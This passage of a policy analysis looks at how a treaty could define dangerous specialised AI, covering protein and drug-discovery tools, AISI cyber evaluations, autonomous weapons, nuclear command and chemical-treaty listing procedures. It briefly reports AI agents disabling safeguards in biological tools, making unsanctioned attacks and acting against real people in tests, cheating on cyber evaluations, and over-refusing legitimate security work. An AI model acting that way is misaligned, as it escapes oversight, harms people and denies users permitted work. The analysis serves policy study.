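Success over the whole sequence was much rarer. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical tasks. It never failed four of them, so multiplying its success rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 2.7%. That is about 1 complete success in 37 attempts. Even this may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers installed the software in advance and supplied correct answers from earlier steps where later ones needed them. They also made no proteins, so nobody knows whether the successful designs would work.

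However, all 15 language models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working on its own, has since designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, and that laboratory experiments validated them. The low success rate is therefore poor evidence of what a general model could do with these tools today. The study also did not compare people working with and without a language model, so it does not show how much one helps.

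The danger in such a case comes from using the two models together. ProteinMPNN alone may be harmless in the hands of someone who can't operate it, and a language model alone may be unable to design a protein that works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that don't appear when testers examine either model separately. The Forum represents companies that build the most advanced general models, so the warning concerns its own members' products.

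If a treaty requires a separate risk assessment for each system, assessors could approve a language model and a protein design tool such as ProteinMPNN but miss the severe risk they could pose together. If the treaty defines a system to include the tools a model uses, assessors can test a language model sold with a connection to ProteinMPNN as one system. Without such a definition, the company selling that product could ask for the model and the tool to be assessed separately.

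The harder case is a user who downloads ProteinMPNN and connects it to a language model at home. Neither the developer of ProteinMPNN nor the developer of the language model built the combined system or knows it exists. The residual clause could make the system unlawful, but the authorities would have to find it before they could enforce the clause, and they could hold only the user responsible for building it.

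Testing every combination of biological tool and language model in advance is impractical. With 57 tools and 15 language models, there are 855 pairs, and far more combinations if a language model can use several tools at once. A treaty body could instead run 72 tests, pairing each biological tool with one strong language model operating it, and each language model with a standard kit of public biological tools. This would miss some dangerous combinations, but it would catch tools that had been safe only because they were hard to use.

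The results would go out of date whenever a much better language model appeared, so the treaty body would have to repeat the tests and tell developers before any new duties began.

Most of those duties should fall on whoever runs the language model. A company that hosts one can check who its users are, record which tools the model operates and stop a suspicious project. The seven refusals suggest that a company can also train a model to decline such work. ProteinMPNN's developers can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum reports from recent experiments that an AI agent may ignore or disable safeguards inside the biological tools, so those safeguards are unlikely to be enough.

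This approach fails for language models that anyone can download, because no company supervises their use. The four downloadable models in the SecureBio study did worse than the two leading models on most tasks, especially those that required running tools. That gap gives regulators some time, but it will probably close, and the treaty would then have to rely more on controls over physical DNA.

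## Applying the definition to chemistry, cyber and weapons systems

A drafter who wrote the residual clause with only biological models in mind would probably cover other fields badly. Drug-discovery software, hacking tools, image-analysis programs and autonomous weapons differ in how much harm they can do, whom they threaten, which tests would identify them and which laws already apply to them.

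### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxins

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, uses AI to look for new medicines. It had to prepare a talk on the misuse of drug-discovery software for a conference on new technology run by the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company turned its own molecule generator toward toxic compounds and had designs for deadly ones in under six hours. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the output as 40,000 candidate molecules.

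Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in 2022 with two outside co-authors, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes their article as a "wake-up call" for the industry.

The experiment showed that a company with ordinary resources could turn a medical tool to harmful use in less than a working day. The program's output included known nerve agents such as VX, so it evidently wasn't nonsense. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Hasnain quotes the researchers' warning that they are "one very small company in a universe of many hundreds" using similar software.

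But nobody made the new molecules to find out whether they would work as weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* calls the result a "computational proof", meaning that the toxicity was a prediction. The program proposed nearly two molecules a second. A laboratory that could handle ten a week would need about 77 years to make and test them all, so more designs would not help an attacker much.

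von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the fear of AI-designed agents on the ground that the world already has enough chemical weapons. The history of terrorism supports this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had known since the 1930s, when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and what limited the death toll was the poor quality of the sarin and the crude way the cult released it. A better molecule would have solved neither problem. The best counterargument is that a new agent might be missing from lists of controlled chemicals and harder for detectors to recognise.

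A chemical attack can be severe, as when Iraq killed thousands at Halabja in 1988. The marginal risk from this program is much harder to establish, and the experiment didn't measure it.

No workable compute threshold would cover such a program, because a threshold low enough to include it would also cover students' hobby projects. Suppose a molecule generator has 10 million parameters and its developer makes 100 training passes over 2 million molecules, each about 50 tokens long. By the usual formula, that takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower threshold in Miotti's treaty. A good gaming graphics card, which can sustain 10 trillion operations per second, would finish the training in about 17 hours.

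A test of intended use would miss the generator for the same reason it misses the protein program. A test of training data wouldn't separate dangerous tools from harmless ones, because even a harmless program has to learn what makes a molecule toxic to avoid designing toxic ones. A direct capability test would be hazardous, as with biological tools, because it would produce another list of possible poisons. Assessors could more safely ask whether a tool can generate new molecules and score their toxicity, but many drug companies have such tools, so having one could justify only light duties.

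The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers much of the danger. It applies to any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or protection. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI. The convention therefore covers a newly invented nerve agent even if it isn't on any list, and a state that used the software to develop one as a weapon would breach the convention. Parties must also criminalize such conduct by people on their territory.

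The remaining case is software that legitimate users hold and no one has yet misused. As with biological tools, secure storage and user checks make more sense than a ban.

### Cyberattacks by general models

In cyber, the most capable publicly measured systems are general models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them in simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of around 20 machines in four sections, where the model starts without passwords and has to steal them. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

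According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including results on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems.

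| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |

The newer version's better score on "The Last Ones" could be luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with one from about 26% to 88%. The newer version's results on "Cooling Tower" are firmer evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that attack before.

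The simulations are also easier than real attacks. The model starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but a real company might shut it out after the first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and that its tests can't establish whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

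Even so, the trend makes it hard to write a capability threshold. AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. If a treaty set its threshold at eight-hour tasks when the best models could manage one-hour tasks, models would reach it in 24 months at the slower rate and about 14 at the faster one, and many treaties take longer than that to enter into force.

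AISI has since tested stronger models. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks involve tampering with software that the intended targets rely on. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests acted against real people and organisations, so a treaty that requires cyber testing has to regulate the laboratories that do it. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its result before accepting its score.

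A cyber system could cross a severity threshold through financial damage without killing anyone. Russian military hackers released the malicious software NotPetya in 2017, and it did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Ukraine was the intended target, but much of the damage fell on companies elsewhere. Any state with computer networks could be a victim. Computer-crime law covers the attackers. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime also requires parties to punish people who make or supply programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes, if they intend that use. It exempts authorised testing. That wording doesn't cover a general model whose developer sells it to help programmers.

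### What purpose-built cyber models add

A clause that covered only specialised systems would miss every model in the table above. It might still be worth having if purpose-built cyber models were more dangerous than the general ones, but the evidence on that is mixed.

OpenAI's specialised cyber model differs from its general one mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber is "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability" over GPT-5.5. In one of its examples, a user asks for an attack on a live server. GPT-5.5 offers defensive checks instead, even to a vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and breaks into a test machine. With the safeguards switched off, assessors should find roughly the same ability in both models. A clause limited to specialised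 systems would therefore cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a few verified customers, but not GPT-5.5, which it sells to everybody.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the cyber version shares its core with the general one but beats much larger models at finding software flaws. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that the cyber version scored 86.2% on CyberGym, the main benchmark. Chrome's security team found that it produced 2.6 times as many correct repairs as the best commercial models. Google says it prioritized repairing flaws over exploiting them and limits access to trusted defenders. However, attackers also need to find flaws, so the ability is still dual-use.

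Some researchers make a stronger case for specialisation. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that general models found only 4–8% of the known flaws in its tests of web applications. Agents that followed a built-in testing method detected more than half when the researchers counted by family of flaw, though the figures aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap came from safeguards that led GPT-5.4 to refuse legitimate requests in two or three of every five runs. The rest seems to come largely from the instructions and tools around a model, which is a good reason for a treaty to assess whole systems.

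Small models can also do well on narrow tasks. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) cites a family of cyber models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that matched or beat GPT-4o at linking vulnerabilities to the underlying type of weakness. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and this is mainly a task for defenders.

A treaty's most worrying case is a general model that somebody downloads and retrains. *xOffense* (2025) describes a system for penetration testing, or authorised break-ins, built on an open model with 32 billion parameters. Retraining a model of that size on a billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of what the MIRI draft allows for modifying an existing model. Under that draft, anyone could make such a system without approval.

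Open models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, restricting access to a closed model will give governments only a few months before open models match it, and the rule will also have to cover retrained versions of open models.

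### The geospatial software control of 2020

In January 2020 the US government restricted exports of a type of specialised AI by specifying how it worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports, except to Canada, of certain programs that analyse satellite images and three-dimensional maps. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, acted because such software might give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or because foreign policy justified the control.

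The rule covers software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition, for this work. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It "provides a graphical user interface that enables the user to identify objects", such as vehicles or houses, and to extract positive and negative samples.
2. It "reduces pixel variation by performing scale, color, and rotational normalization" on the positive samples, so that the same object looks alike in different pictures.
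3. It "trains a Deep Convolutional Neural Network to detect the object of interest" from the samples.
4. It uses the trained network to identify objects in images by "matching the rotational pattern" of the samples with that of the objects.

An exporter can check these criteria without forecasting any harm, a great improvement on "severe security risks". They also exclude nearly all harmless software. But a developer can escape the control by changing a single feature. The launcher-finding system discussed earlier would escape it if its operators typed commands instead of using a graphical interface, or if its makers used a newer type of neural network. A copy containing only the trained network would also escape, because it could no longer train anything, even though the trained network is the part an enemy would most want.

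Each criterion that drafters add with "and" narrows a definition. If each of the four features appeared independently in 70% of the tools that mattered, only 24% of those tools would have all four. The drafters could have covered more tools by requiring any two of the four features, or by defining the software by what it achieves and listing the features as examples.

The control would expire after a year unless the bureau extended it. The bureau could do so twice, provided the United States had proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau extended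 the control for a final year, to 6 January 2023.

Any further extension needed a formal finding by a senior official and a published notice. The bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, last updated in January 2025, lists no amendment after 2022 and still gives January 2023 as the end date, as does CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy checked in June 2026. The control therefore appears to have lapsed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), a law firm, explained that without agreement at Wassenaar the software would fall back into EAR99, the catch-all category for goods on no specific list, which exporters can usually ship without a licence.

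The entry is no longer in force, but it is still in the regulations, next to one for an epoxy coating with an end date in 2016. An exporter who reads only the description could easily think the control still applies.

The 2020 rule has a more basic limitation as a model for a treaty, which is that it protected an American advantage. It kept the software from foreigners but did not limit American use. A state that feared the launcher-finding system would want that use limited. Rivals negotiating a mutual limit on such software could still borrow the rule's technical style, preferably with looser criteria.

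### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people define these weapons by what they do. Lethal autonomous weapons, some of which do not rely on AI, select and engage targets without human intervention, so the operator may not know exactly what they will hit or when.

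A 2023 Pentagon directive uses a similar functional definition that covers a wide range of weapons, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In 2018, China proposed a much narrower category, covering only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

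| Characterisation | Gun that automatically shoots down missiles aimed at a ship | Drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself but can be recalled | Drone whose operator approves each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets without human intervention | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Does so and targets people | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Humans cannot meaningfully control it | Probably not covered | Disputed | Disputed if approval is a formality |
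| China's 2018 proposal | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

These definitions also support different policies. A government can accept the broad functional definition in a treaty that only restricts how armies use the weapons, but it might refuse to ban everything the definition covers because its navy depends on automatic missile defence. A ban based on China's definition would affect hardly any weapon a military would want.

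Human control is harder to judge when software recommends strikes and a person approves each one. An officer who has to check 100 proposed targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and "approval" may mean little more than pressing a button.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, even though it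 uses large numbers of drones in its own defence.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and delegates then argued for hours about a few words, finishing after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

They agreed on a weaker plan. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee a month earlier to call for negotiations. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous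 weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions.

The result is slightly better than it looks, because the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. States may be closer to agreeing on the content of the rules than on whether to be bound by them.

### A dangerous-AI treaty or arms control

Miotti's treaty applies to military use, so a government could argue that an autonomous weapon falls within the residual clause. But a single weapon would rarely meet a severity threshold. A drone that kills three people falls far short of 50 deaths, and killing many more would take a large swarm or many separate attacks. The threat depends on how many weapons an army owns, a familiar subject for arms control, and has little to do with how capable the software is.

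A treaty about AI would also draw an odd boundary between weapons with the same effects. If two armies had missiles that chose the same targets, one using a neural network and the other using fixed rules about heat and shape, only the first would clearly contain AI. International humanitarian law already applies to both, because it requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever technology they use.

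People who favour a dangerous-AI treaty can reply that the existing talks have produced no binding rule in more than a decade, and that a new treaty would not need the consent of every military power. That is a reason to leave the consensus process, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Some observers quoted by InfoCom want states to consider this option. But it doesn't justify putting weapons into the residual clause. Governments that refused to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons would be unlikely to accept a ban on them there, and might reject the rest of the treaty because of it.

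An exclusion for weapons should cover only the weapon itself and its targeting functions, to avoid the loophole for army laboratories in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Any model that could help cause mass deaths should stay within the treaty, whoever owns it. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get autonomous weapons that target people, and neither treaty would do much to prevent this without controls on sales and parts.

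### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of severe harm to everyone, yet the existing commitments about AI's role in their use are brief political statements. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement, and neither created a legal duty or a way to check compliance.

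The 2022 wording is broader because it covers more than the final decision. A president who makes the final decision satisfies the 2024 statement even if software selected all the evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A promise that covers only the final order would not require a person to make that kind of judgement earlier in the process.

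Better software would reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Suppose also that a warning system always detects an attack but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, about 99 of every 100 would still be false, and officers might trust the system more.

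The test here should therefore be a program's place in the chain of command, not its capability. A very simple program that could launch missiles automatically would be more dangerous than a highly capable one that forecast the weather for submarines. Nuclear-armed states should turn the 2022 wording into a binding agreement of their own. They could verify some of it by exchanging descriptions of their procedures, but they would never show each other the software.

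### Where the cases pull the definition apart

| System | Could the harm be severe? | Whose security is at stake | Test that would find it | Law or commitment that already applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery generator | Yes, but how much the tool adds is unknown | People in any state | Review of capability, without making toxins | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Cyber model | Yes, mainly in money | Any state with computer networks | Measured capability | Computer-crime law |
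| Geospatial software | Only indirectly | A military rival's | Intended use or a technical description | The US control has apparently lapsed |
| Autonomous weapon | Depends on the number in use | Enemy forces and nearby civilians | Function | International humanitarian law |
| AI in nuclear command | Yes, to an extreme degree | Everyone's | Place in the chain of command | Political statements |

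Neither specialisation nor training compute decides any of these cases, although measuring compute will identify most of the large general models that have strong cyber abilities. In every row, the same or similar software also has a use that somebody will defend, in medicine, network security or protection against attack.

The cases differ in what makes a system dangerous. The drug-discovery generator and the cyber models are dangerous because of an ability that anyone who copied the software would have. Inspectors can in principle assess that ability, and a state loses little security by protecting the software if its rivals have to do the same. The danger of the launcher-finding system depends on who owns it and which missiles it can find. The same program might be used to look for flooded villages after a storm, and it would get the same score on a capability test.

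A drafter who tries to cover all five rows with one phrase will end up with something like "severe global or national security risks". A more practical treaty would limit the residual clause to abilities that could cause mass deaths or enormous damage whoever uses them, and leave targeting software, autonomous weapons and nuclear command to agreements between the states that have them. The two regimes will sometimes cover the same product. If an army used a general model both to break into networks and to steer drones, the AI treaty should apply to the model because of its hacking ability, and the weapons agreement to what the drones do.

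## Drafting a category that can be applied and updated

Even if a residual clause is limited to abilities that could cause mass deaths or enormous damage, developers must be able to find out whether it covers their programs, and it must also cover programs that nobody has built yet. A precise list makes it easier for developers to check, while a broad rule is better at covering future programs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, combines a list with a broad rule.

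### The chemical rule and its lists

The broad rule, called the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical except those people hold for permitted purposes such as industry, farming and medicine. Article II extends it to ingredients, and requires the type and amount of a chemical to fit the purpose. One nitrogen mustard, for example, is both a cancer drug and a blister agent. A hospital may keep a few grams of it, but an army could not plausibly claim that several tonnes were for medical use.

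The Convention then adds three schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection.

| Schedule | What belongs in it | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known weapons and similar chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry makes only in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
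| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, with lighter inspections |

The Chemical Weapons Convention classifies chemicals by their usefulness as well as their danger. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but it is in the least restrictive schedule because the plastics industry needs it. By the same logic, a protein-design program that vaccine makers rely on should not be on a treaty's strictest list, however deadly its designs could be.

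Many entries cover families of molecules. The entry that includes sarin also covers related compounds with a side chain of up to ten carbon atoms, so a chemist can't avoid it by adding a carbon atom to sarin.

Changing the lists is much easier than changing the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the parties want it. No state may vote against the amendment, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. A change to the list of chemicals takes a shorter route:

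1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council, a group of 41 states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of the proposal.
4. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands.
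5. If a party does object, the full conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

### The Novichok decision

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list it. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The Government of Canada's treaty series dates the Director-General's evaluation of the proposal to 14 December, one day before the deadline.

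Russia made a rival proposal. Russia and Burundi objected to the Council's two decisions on 9 April 2019, so both proposals went to the full conference (CBW Events, 2019). Russia then revised its text, and it stopped opposing the Novichok listing once other states had accepted its alternative (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). According to Chemistry World, they added five new families of compounds, the first additions since the Convention took effect in 1997.

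The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, the same steps could have taken about 360 days.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because the general purpose criterion had banned Novichoks as weapons from the start. Listing them added strict declaration and inspection duties, as Costanzi Research explains, and a Russian objection could postpone only those duties.

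The episode also shows the limits of a broad rule. A former Soviet chemist had published the structures of Novichok agents in 2008, but states did not list them until someone used one in an attack. For the ten years in between, laboratories had no duty to declare small amounts, so inspectors had little reason to look for them.

### Germs and drugs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies only on a broad rule that its parties may not develop or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write it, then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Scher and colleagues note that the parties strengthen the treaty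 mainly through non-binding confidence-building measures, which they agree at conferences every five years.

This record is a warning for AI because germs are more like software than chemicals are. Someone can grow a large stock of them from a tiny sample, so inspectors learn little by weighing what a laboratory holds.

The United Nations drug conventions take the opposite approach and control only the substances on their lists. Under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process of listing a substance by notifying the UN Secretary-General. A WHO expert committee then examines the drug's effects, its potential for abuse and its medical uses. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, must accept the WHO's medical and scientific assessment but may also weigh social and economic factors. The Commission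 needs a two-thirds vote to add a substance. Its decision normally binds parties after 180 days, and any party can ask another UN body to review it.

That division of labour, with scientists assessing a substance's effects and governments deciding how to respond, is worth copying. The 1961 convention also lets the Commission order provisional controls while the experts carry out their assessment.

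But chemists can get around lists that name individual molecules by making new ones. Authorities have identified more than a thousand new psychoactive substances, many of them slight variations on controlled drugs. The lists are also slow to shrink. Cannabis stayed in the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention until December 2020, when the Commission voted 27 to 25 to remove it.

### Where software differs

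WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) gives the world's declared stockpile of chemical weapons as 72,304 tonnes. Inspectors verified its destruction, which finished in 2023. Nobody could verify the destruction of a computer program, because a copy on one hidden memory stick would be enough to restore it.

The general purpose criterion is also harder to apply to software, because software can be copied. Under the criterion, tonnes of mustard agent are evidence that an army intends to use it as a weapon, but one copy of a protein program is as useful to an attacker as a thousand. Drafters therefore have to rely on evidence of purpose other than quantity. A laboratory might arouse suspicion if it removes a model's safeguards, trains the model on toxin data unrelated to any declared project, or hides the work from its own safety committee.

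Lists of AI systems would also go out of date faster. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 18-fold in the 600 days it took to list Novichoks. Even at AISI's earlier, slower rate, it would grow more than fivefold. A treaty that lists AI systems needs a procedure for updating the list that takes weeks.

The other difference is that a nerve agent is deadly in itself, whereas a protein-design program harms nobody until someone makes what it designs. A laboratory can measure the toxicity of VX once and rely on the result, but the danger of ProteinMPNN depends partly on which language models can operate it. Its listing could therefore become wrong even if the program never changed.

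### What the two AI drafts provide

The yearly conferences in Miotti's treaty would review the compute thresholds and discuss other threats, but Articles III and X give them no voting rule and no power to list a system. The proposed agency could not list systems either. Article VIII requires states to report "dangerous capabilities" but assigns no one to act on the reports. States would handle disputes through negotiation.

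The treaty also has no amendment article, so the customary rules would apply, and an amendment would bind only the states that accept it. If most parties later added a list of biological tools, the state with the most lenient law could decline the amendment and remain a party to the original treaty.

The MIRI draft has a much better process for updating its definitions and limits. Its Coalition Technical Body would have a Director-General and specialist divisions, and could propose changes to technical definitions. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them.

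The Council would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI's *Summary* says these two may "perhaps ultimately" be its only members. In a dispute, an accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council would then decide the case by consensus, so it could not rule against the United States or China without that country's agreement.

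Neither draft contains a procedure for designating a specialised system on the grounds that it is dangerous. The MIRI draft comes closest, because it lets the technical body pause worrying training runs, including whole classes of runs, though not runs too small to monitor. Article XIII lets the body test models from declared training runs, and Scher and colleagues expect it to look for dangerous abilities in particular fields. The results would inform changes to the thresholds and research limits. But if a test found that a small biology model could help design a pandemic virus, the body could not designate that model.

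It could do the reverse, because its exemptions for activities such as medical technology can apply even to runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article VIII states that drug discovery and other specialised research is "permitted and encouraged". The body might try to use its power to elaborate the definition of "dangerous AI activities", but that definition concerns only the risk of superintelligence, and changing an article's purpose requires an amendment. On paper, amendments are easy to make under this draft because they take effect once the Council agrees. Washington and Beijing could therefore add a designation procedure without anyone else's agreement.

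### Choices in a designation procedure

Any party should be able to propose a listing, as under the chemical treaty. The head of the technical body should have the same right, because governments may hesitate to accuse an ally. Outside scientists could send evidence to the body but not force a review, because the body might otherwise spend its time on thousands of complaints.

The standard of proof should depend on what a listing does. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous enough to list, *W* the cost of wrongly listing a harmless system, and *L* the cost of leaving a dangerous one unlisted. Listing is worthwhile when

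*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

Suppose a listing requires only secure storage and user checks, and missing a dangerous system would do nine times as much harm as listing a harmless one. The body should then list any system with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a listing amounts to a ban that would end vaccine work, listing a harmless system might do three times as much harm as missing a dangerous one, and the body should wait until it is 75% sure the system is dangerous. Nobody can calculate *W* and *L* exactly, but a treaty with a single standard of proof will almost certainly set the wrong standard for one of these two kinds of listing.

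Emergency listing is essential for software, because a model that has been public for a month can't be withdrawn. MIRI's 30-day listing period is probably too short to test a biological model safely. Ninety days would be more realistic, with a rule against repeating the listing on the same evidence.

Classified evidence is harder to use. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used intelligence from member states to decide where to inspect, including in North Korea. An AI treaty could likewise let intelligence start a review but require the technical body to verify the danger independently before any permanent listing. The intelligence service could then protect its source, and the accused state would have a test result it could contest.

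Research and defensive work need an exemption, because someone has to study dangerous models to protect people from them. The chemical treaty limits the equivalent exemption by weight. An AI treaty would have to limit it by place, allowing the work only at named facilities, including military ones, that inspectors can visit. Inspectors would need to see confidential code and data there. The MIRI draft has a useful arrangement for this, in which staff get supervised, logged access but may not take storage devices out of the building.

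A developer whose system is listed should have the right to appeal to people who did not make the decision. The system should stay on the list during the appeal, because a delay could benefit the developer as much as winning.

Expiry dates make a body review old decisions. Finke considers a fixed time limit easy to verify, but warns that developers who expect a limit on AI to end could prepare to expand, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal. A control could also expire by accident, as seems to have happened with the US control on geospatial software. A review date with a grace period would be safer. Finke also points out that governments may disagree with any expert council about how much risk is acceptable, so the treaty should include the criteria for removal.

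| Choice | How it can go wrong | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | Governments target rivals and protect allies | Hardly any proposal concerns an ally's system |
| Standard of proof | The body waits for an attack, or lists harmless tools | Unlisted systems appear in attacks, or many appeals succeed |
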